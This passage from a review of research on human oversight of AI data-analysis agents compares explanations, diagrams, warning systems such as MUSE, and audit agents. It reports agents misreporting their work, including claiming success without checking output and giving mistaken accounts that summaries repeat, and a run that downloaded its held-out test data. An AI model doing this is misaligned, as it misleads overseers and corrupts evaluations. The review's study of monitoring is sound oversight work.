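Comments from the web-agent study fit this argument. People who wrongly accepted an answer most often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". Others relied on the presence of evidence without looking at every screenshot behind it.

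Even with an accurate diagram, Alex could have made the same mistake about the November returns by agreeing with every step and still accepting the wrong number.

Experiments on written explanations also give some support. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions correctly 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

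Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked five groups of 25 people to judge answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each group saw a different kind of explanation. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
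| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their results support this less clearly than the paper suggests. The model's full reasoning made people more willing to accept right answers and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument for the answer increased acceptance of both, but acceptance of wrong answers rose only about four points, a small difference with 25 people per group.

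A stronger sign of persuasion is that people who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers that came with it, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

Seeing the process can also expose a mistake. In the web-agent study, one task was to find hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant using the flowchart noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, and rejected the answer. Others became suspicious when the agent took a route they wouldn't have chosen. These participants compared the agent's steps with their own idea of what it should have done, much as the WaitGPT participant did who already had a rough plan for the analysis.

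Hiding the process also has drawbacks. Some people found the list of requirements hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them. One said the context was "very torn apart". They often went back to the full record, so the list was partly a guide to the process.

Another option is to include reasons to doubt the answer. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. That is promising, but the acceptance rate was only seven points lower than in the group that saw no explanation, and people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. For a data analysis, a useful argument against might be that the total counts units when the question may mean products. This would help only if the model generated that objection.

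### When a diagram helps

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that compared graphs with text that had the same content. A language model produced reasons for an answer, which were shown either as organised text or as a graph with boxes for claims and coloured lines for support and objections. The 204 participants worked on either verbal logic problems, such as deducing the order of seven objects, or visual puzzles, in which they completed a pattern of shapes. They first gave their own answer, then saw the model's reasons and could change their answer. A third of the reasons argued for a wrong answer.

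On hard verbal problems, people with the graph followed wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often than people with text. On easy ones, the graph didn't help. On the visual puzzles, the graph made people 23 points less likely to correct the model's mistakes and 19 points more likely to reject right answers. They also spent less time on each puzzle (28 seconds rather than 37).

Wang and colleagues argue that the graph matches the structure of a logic problem, since each box is a claim and each line an inference. A visual puzzle requires people to look at the shapes, and a graph of statements about the shapes can make them feel they understand without checking the shapes themselves. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every result. If the graph mainly made bad reasoning more convincing, people should have accepted more wrong answers, but the researchers don't report a significant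 increase. The clearest error was that people rejected more correct answers.

People were also less satisfied with the graph on the verbal problems, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on the visual puzzles, where it did harm. This is a good reason to give less weight to the favourable ratings in studies of data-analysis tools, including WaitGPT. The graph helped on the verbal problems mainly among people who said they enjoy thinking hard, which suggests that a diagram won't help much if the user only glances at it.

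The maths study and the web-agent study probably disagree partly because their errors came from different sources. Zhou and colleagues planted errors, which tend to contradict something in the same solution. In the bathroom problem, for example, a box that turns 60 inches into 6 feet is wrong wherever it appears. The web agent made its own errors because they fitted its reading of the task, and a person who reads the task the same way will find them just as natural. The SleuthBench and Argo-Bench failures in data analysis are mostly of this second kind, so detection rates from planted errors are likely to overestimate how often people would catch them.

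The information on the screen matters as well. A maths problem contains every fact the student needs, and the students knew much more maths than the problems required. The aquarium question didn't specify whether the family lived in Washington State, which affects the price, or which day's price to use, and checking the steps more carefully wouldn't have supplied those facts. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which describes a diagram that automatically marks faulty steps in a model's reasoning, notes a similar limit. It says that a red box suits mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong, and that the design hasn't been tested where errors are a matter of interpretation.

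Data analysis involves both kinds of mistake, so each result applies to part of it. The maths result should carry over best to errors like the lecturer's join, where eight scores go into a box and four rows come out. It should carry over less well to a column of thousands of values, because a box can't display all the rows that hold the evidence. The web-agent result is more relevant when the user's question has two readings, or when the code relies on an unchecked assumption about the data. The size of that effect is uncertain, though, because the studies were small and people judge screenshots differently from tables.

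For those cases, a list of requirements and assumptions has an advantage over a diagram because it describes the result the user should expect. An entry such as "counts units, not distinct products" would have shown Alex the problem, and in Phasewise and Stepwise he could have edited it. But the researchers in the web-agent study wrote their lists by hand. A model that writes its own list can leave out the assumption that matters, and two participants worried about this when they saw a list with few or no entries.

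## What helps people check an agent that runs for many steps?

When an agent works for half an hour or for days, people can't read everything it did, so they need help finding the steps worth checking. The best evidence comes from two small studies in which a second model read the first one's records. In one, people with repair tools fixed more of the problems that the second model flagged than people who had the same kind of warnings without the tools, but they completed no more tasks correctly. In the other, four reviewers with an audit agent found far more planted errors than four with only the code, though each still missed about nine in ten.

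### Why one diagram isn't enough

WaitGPT draws a diagram of the code for one request at a time. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long research projects in which a directing model hands tasks, called queries, to other agents. One economics project took 160 queries over seven rounds, and the great majority went to an agent that writes and runs code. Drawing every script would give the economist more than a hundred diagrams, none of which would show why the system dropped a line of inquiry or which results support the final report.

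In *AdaLens*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) considered trees, node-link diagrams and dataflow graphs for showing a long analysis in a single diagram, and rejected them all. These forms work when the steps depend on one another in a clear way. In a long run, however, several plans proceed at once, one summary contains many findings, and the same column appears in otherwise unrelated branches. If a diagram drew every relation as a line between two boxes, a reader couldn't tell which lines showed data passing between steps.

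Watching the agent doesn't help much. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who regularly used agents for coding, research and design. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One stopped a run because the agent was "looking at the wrong folder", but most found the running log illegible. A user without a technical background had given up on judging it and said, "I basically trust it".

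### MUSE: stages, levels and warnings

In MUSE, a second agent reads the log of the analysis agent. The analysis agent, a version of Claude Code, goes through seven fixed stages, from understanding the objective to writing a final report. MUSE runs alongside it, so the user can ask about a finished stage while the analysis agent is still training a model.

The working agent prints a marker whenever it finishes a stage, and MUSE cuts the log at these markers. A language model then describes each stage at five levels of detail, and the user moves between them with a slider. Suppose the shop owner asks again for the average refund per order, and the agent first cleans her file of six orders. The stage might look like this (an invented example):

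| Level | What it contains | Cleaning the refund file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title | Data cleaning |
| 2 | Short summary | Removed incomplete orders and saved a clean file |
| 3 | List of sub-steps | Load the orders, drop rows with missing values, save the result |
| 4 | Detailed actions | Ran `dropna()` on the whole table and wrote `data_cleaned.csv` |
| 5 | Code, commands and output | The script and everything it printed |

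The command `dropna()` deletes every row with a blank, so three of the six orders disappear and both averages come out too high. At level 2 this sounds like routine data cleaning. The owner might not see that half of her orders are gone until level 5, and then only if the script printed the row counts.

Warnings are meant to help the user decide when to inspect a stage in detail. A model checks each finished stage against 20 rules that Chen and colleagues wrote after studying agents on 20 machine-learning tasks. Thirteen rules cover problems with the data, such as deleting rows too broadly or joining tables without checking the key, and seven cover problems with the agent's conduct, such as reporting success without checking the output. If the model finds one of these problems, a badge appears on the stage, and the user can ask for the reason and open the line of code responsible.

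A MUSE user can also choose from suggested repairs. In the paper's scenario, a sales manager named Johnny sees a warning that `dropna()` has removed the early records of each store's sales history, and he picks "Keep rows with partial history". MUSE combines his choice with the details of the stage and sends an instruction to the working agent, so he doesn't have to find the relevant part of the log or explain it in a message. The agent then restarts from that stage and redoes everything after it.

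If a result has no warning, the user can highlight it and click "Help me verify". MUSE proposes three to five checks, and if the chosen check needs code, it writes a separate script that leaves the original files alone. Johnny highlights an R² of 0.9296, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match the real sales. He chooses to have it recomputed because that seems fastest, and feels assured when it matches. But recomputing only confirms the arithmetic, not whether the test was fair, for example whether the model had trained only on sales from before the period it was predicting. A list of checks helps people who don't know what to check, but they may still choose an easy check over a useful one.

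### The MUSE study

Chen and colleagues gave 15 people, in fields from botany to computer science, two 30-minute prediction tasks each. Five people saw the agent's raw log. Five saw three-layer summaries modelled on DiLLS, an earlier tool for diagnosing agents, along with warnings produced by the same method as MUSE's, but had no built-in way to act on the warnings. The other five used MUSE. A task counted as a success only if the experimenters found no mistake in how the final program prepared the data, chose a model and tested it.

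| | Raw log | Layered summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings raised | None | 39 | 36 |
| Warnings fixed per person | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

A gap at least as large as the one between five successes and nine would arise by chance about one time in seven (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14). This overstates the evidence for a difference, because the test treats two tasks by the same person as independent. MUSE users were significantly faster than people with the raw log, but not significantly faster than people with the layered summaries.

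In the published results for each participant, the six people who had long computer-science training or had built agents succeeded on all 12 of their tasks, whichever interface they used. The other nine succeeded on one task in six with the raw log, and on five in six with either the layered summaries or MUSE. These groups are tiny, but the pattern makes sense, since a summary should help most when the reader can't follow the log.

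Even so, the success rate is weak evidence of whether people noticed errors. All seven failed tasks are recorded as taking the full 30 minutes, and every successful one ended sooner. People seem to have failed because they ran out of time before getting a sound program, not because they accepted a faulty one and stopped.

The warnings are a more direct test. MUSE users fixed about 14 of their 36 warnings, while people with the layered summaries fixed about four of 39. A button that sends the repair to the right place evidently leads people to make more repairs. But the layered-summary users succeeded just as often, so many of the warnings must have concerned things that the experimenters didn't count as mistakes. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many warnings were correct or how many errors went unflagged.

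People most consistently acted on warnings about method, especially single-split evaluation, and requested seven revisions. Warnings about what the data meant led to only two revisions and one question, although unverified assumptions about columns made up more than half of all warnings. Testing a model on more than one split is a standard repair that a user can approve without knowing the data, but a suggested repair can't establish what a blank refund value means.

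The researchers had instructed the working agent to use a single split to keep runs short, and MUSE then warned about the single split. The popular repair undid the effect of that instruction, which accounts for part of the gain in warnings fixed.

People with the layered summaries were the least confident, even though they succeeded far more often than people with the raw log. Two of them complained that they couldn't verify results without digging into files, and one said there was "no way to verify the results directly". People in this group may have been less confident because they were more aware of what they hadn't checked. MUSE users' high confidence was justified on these tasks, but they made few checks, using the verification feature five times in ten tasks.

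### AdaLens: following the columns

AdaLens is for analyses that branch, where one model plans and several others carry out its plans at the same time. The interface draws the run as a storyline, a kind of chart designed to show which characters in a film share a scene, with the dataset's columns in place of the characters.

The chart shows time from left to right. Each plan is a card, which turns into a summary when the work is finished and contains a small symbol for each finding. A line for each data column runs through the chart and enters the cards and findings that use that column. Between steps, the lines for the same column merge and then split again. A column's label is larger when more findings in that step involve it. Clicking a finding opens the code, output and plots behind it.

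The chart could expose some omissions. If the shop owner asks for sales by region, she would expect lines for `region`, `amount` and `status` to enter the card. If the `status` line is missing, the agent can't have excluded the returned orders. She would still have to notice that it's missing, but a file has fewer columns than a long script has steps. The chart can't show whether the filter on `status` is right, and it is accurate only if the system lists the columns correctly.

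The user can click a summary, finding or column to steer what the planning model does next:

- Focus gives a direction more attention.
- Ignore steers later plans away from it.
- Elaborate asks for a deeper explanation of one finding.

These requests don't interrupt plans already under way. Separate controls let the user create, launch, pause, modify or terminate a single plan while the others continue. In one case study, a social media analyst wanted to understand an unexplained column called `hot_degree`. AdaLens proposed two plans, one for categorical and yes-or-no columns and one for numerical columns. He paused both, ended the first and ran the second. After the second plan identified three related columns, he asked for a formula based on them and got one with an R² of 0.9466.

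He saved time and computing costs, but this kind of steering can also hide errors. If a category such as account type affected the score, he had already ended the plan that might have revealed this. Liu and colleagues don't report that he checked the formula any other way.

AdaLens received an excellent score of 87.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire. The score comes from 12 students who spent 15 minutes on set tasks and 10 minutes exploring. The study had no baseline and did not measure whether anyone detected an error. The recordings offer a little indirect evidence of checking, because 11 of the 12 students went back to earlier findings without prompting to look at the columns or evidence behind them. Several students said that seeing the process increased their trust, confidence or sense of control, which could be good or bad depending on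 whether the analysis was right. The social media analyst warned that in a long timeline "it becomes easy to get lost in the middle".

### Comparing several runs of the same task

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so another way to find weak points is to run the agent several times and see where the runs differ. Comparing the runs by reading logs is hard because two runs may reach the same point with different tools and in a different order.

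*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lines up the runs by what the agent has found out instead of what it did. An information node is a point where the agent has learned something, for example "has the current share price". To suggest nodes, the system converts each of the coordinating agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Where two neighbouring messages differ sharply, it starts a new segment, on the assumption that the agent has moved on to something new. A language model describes each segment, and the developer edits, merges or deletes the suggestions before using them.

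The interface then draws the runs as a Sankey diagram, in which bands flow from node to node and a thicker band means more runs. Green means success, red means failure, and orange means failure then recovery. The developer can click a band to compare the actions of each run and then read the original log.

A developer who had advised on the tool's design tried it on five runs of a task to rebalance a share portfolio, none of which had finished. The diagram showed that they had failed at different points, some because the agent couldn't find a file and others while looking up prices. Runs that kept searching websites got stuck in a loop, while some recovered after the agent wrote a script to fetch the prices. This difference gives the developer something specific to change. The evaluation consisted of this case and expert interviews, with no controlled test.

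The same idea might help an ordinary user with an ambiguous question. If Alex had asked about the November returns five times and received 5, 2, 5, 5 and 2, he would have learned from the disagreement that "items" had two readings. He would have learned much less from five identical answers, since a model can misread a question the same way every time.

### An audit agent for the research record

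DiscoveryAgent saves its state after every query, along with the code, the data and the reasoning at that point. An audit agent can search these records and answer questions such as which analysis supports a claim. Reviewers used a read-only form of the audit agent, which can't change or rerun the research.

Queen and colleagues first tested the audit agent without people. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a number or deleting a caveat. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol then labeled each claim, with an F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. When the auditor had no access to the research record, its score fell to 0.268, so it relied on the evidence rather than on suspicious wording.

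How the record was organised also mattered. The same auditor did worse when it checked reports by two other systems. In one case, it failed in all three audits to notice that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose and test a model. The evidence was in the files but spread across separate experiments.

For the experiment with people, Queen and colleagues generated a research paper from an unfinished project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They planted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the logs, after removing ones that were too easy or almost impossible to find. Eight participants each had an hour to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the saved records and the audit agent.

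| | Paper and code | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people with only the code found one planted error between them in four hours of work. The four with the audit agent found 14 times as many, but they still averaged only 3.5 each, about a tenth of the 36 errors. With groups this small, one or two strong reviewers could have made much of the difference.

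One group had AI help and the saved records while the other had neither, so the comparison doesn't isolate what DiscoveryAgent contributed. An ordinary coding agent with access to the same code might have closed part of the gap. The experiment did not determine whether the problems that matched no planted error were genuine flaws or false alarms.

The planted errors also made the paper contradict the record, which an auditor with the record can detect. A silent error in an analysis creates no such contradiction, because the report and the code agree and both are wrong. The evidence that audits can catch silent errors is anecdotal but encouraging. In a genetics project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, such as CD, which undermined the conclusions of that round. The audit agent also found that an earlier run had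 downloaded the data meant for its final test, and traced the download to a particular round. Queen and colleagues went back to the saved state before that round, tightened the restrictions and continued from there.

### When one model checks another for the user

A second model helps most clearly by reading what people won't. It can also link a claim to the script behind it and put the answer in plain language, which probably explains why people without technical training did much better with summaries in the MUSE study. But the user then depends on what the second model reads and reports.

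MUSE instructs the model to flag a stage with a warning badge only when it has concrete evidence. This reduces false alarms, but a stage without a badge may be one where the model was unsure. The user could easily mistake it for a stage that passed, much like a green cell in ViseGPT.

The model also judges one stage at a time, so it can miss a problem that appears only when two stages are compared. Its listed inputs are the rules, the stage name, the log, the code and the agent's report, but not the user's question. With the November returns, it would receive code that adds up a quantity column and a report that gives the total, neither of which would break a rule. Giving the auditor the question would help only if it interpreted "items" differently from the first model.

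Summaries have a similar weakness. MUSE's summariser takes the working agent's report as one of its inputs, and in AdaLens the agents that do the analysis also write the summaries. A summary can therefore repeat an agent's mistaken account of its work, which then looks like independent confirmation. Both systems let users inspect the code and output, but users who find the summary convincing have little reason to.

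Audit agents also make mistakes, and a reviewer who trusts them may report errors that don't exist. In one session of the DiscoveryAgent experiment, the agent wrongly reported a numerical error in the paper. When the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the number, the agent worked out that the two values measured different things and withdrew the claim.

Lee, Kuo and Ma (2026), in *Agentic Dashboards*, argue that a traceable result can still be invalid, and that ordinary program rules should enforce the most important checks so that these checks don't depend on a model's interpretation. For example, a rule could stop the run whenever a join changes the number of orders. They also propose testing whether experts notice when an agent goes wrong and how much work they need to recover. The MUSE study came closest to this by counting repairs, but it didn't establish whether the repaired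 steps had been wrong.

A second model may be more useful for raising questions than for giving verdicts. The study of people waiting for agents also tested Sidecar, a side chat that reads the run and lists decisions the agent made without being asked. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, and the user decides what to pass on to the agent. Participants noticed choices that their requests had left open and that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. Their mental workload also rose, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. The 16 participants built web applications and generated videos, so the results may not carry over to data analysis.
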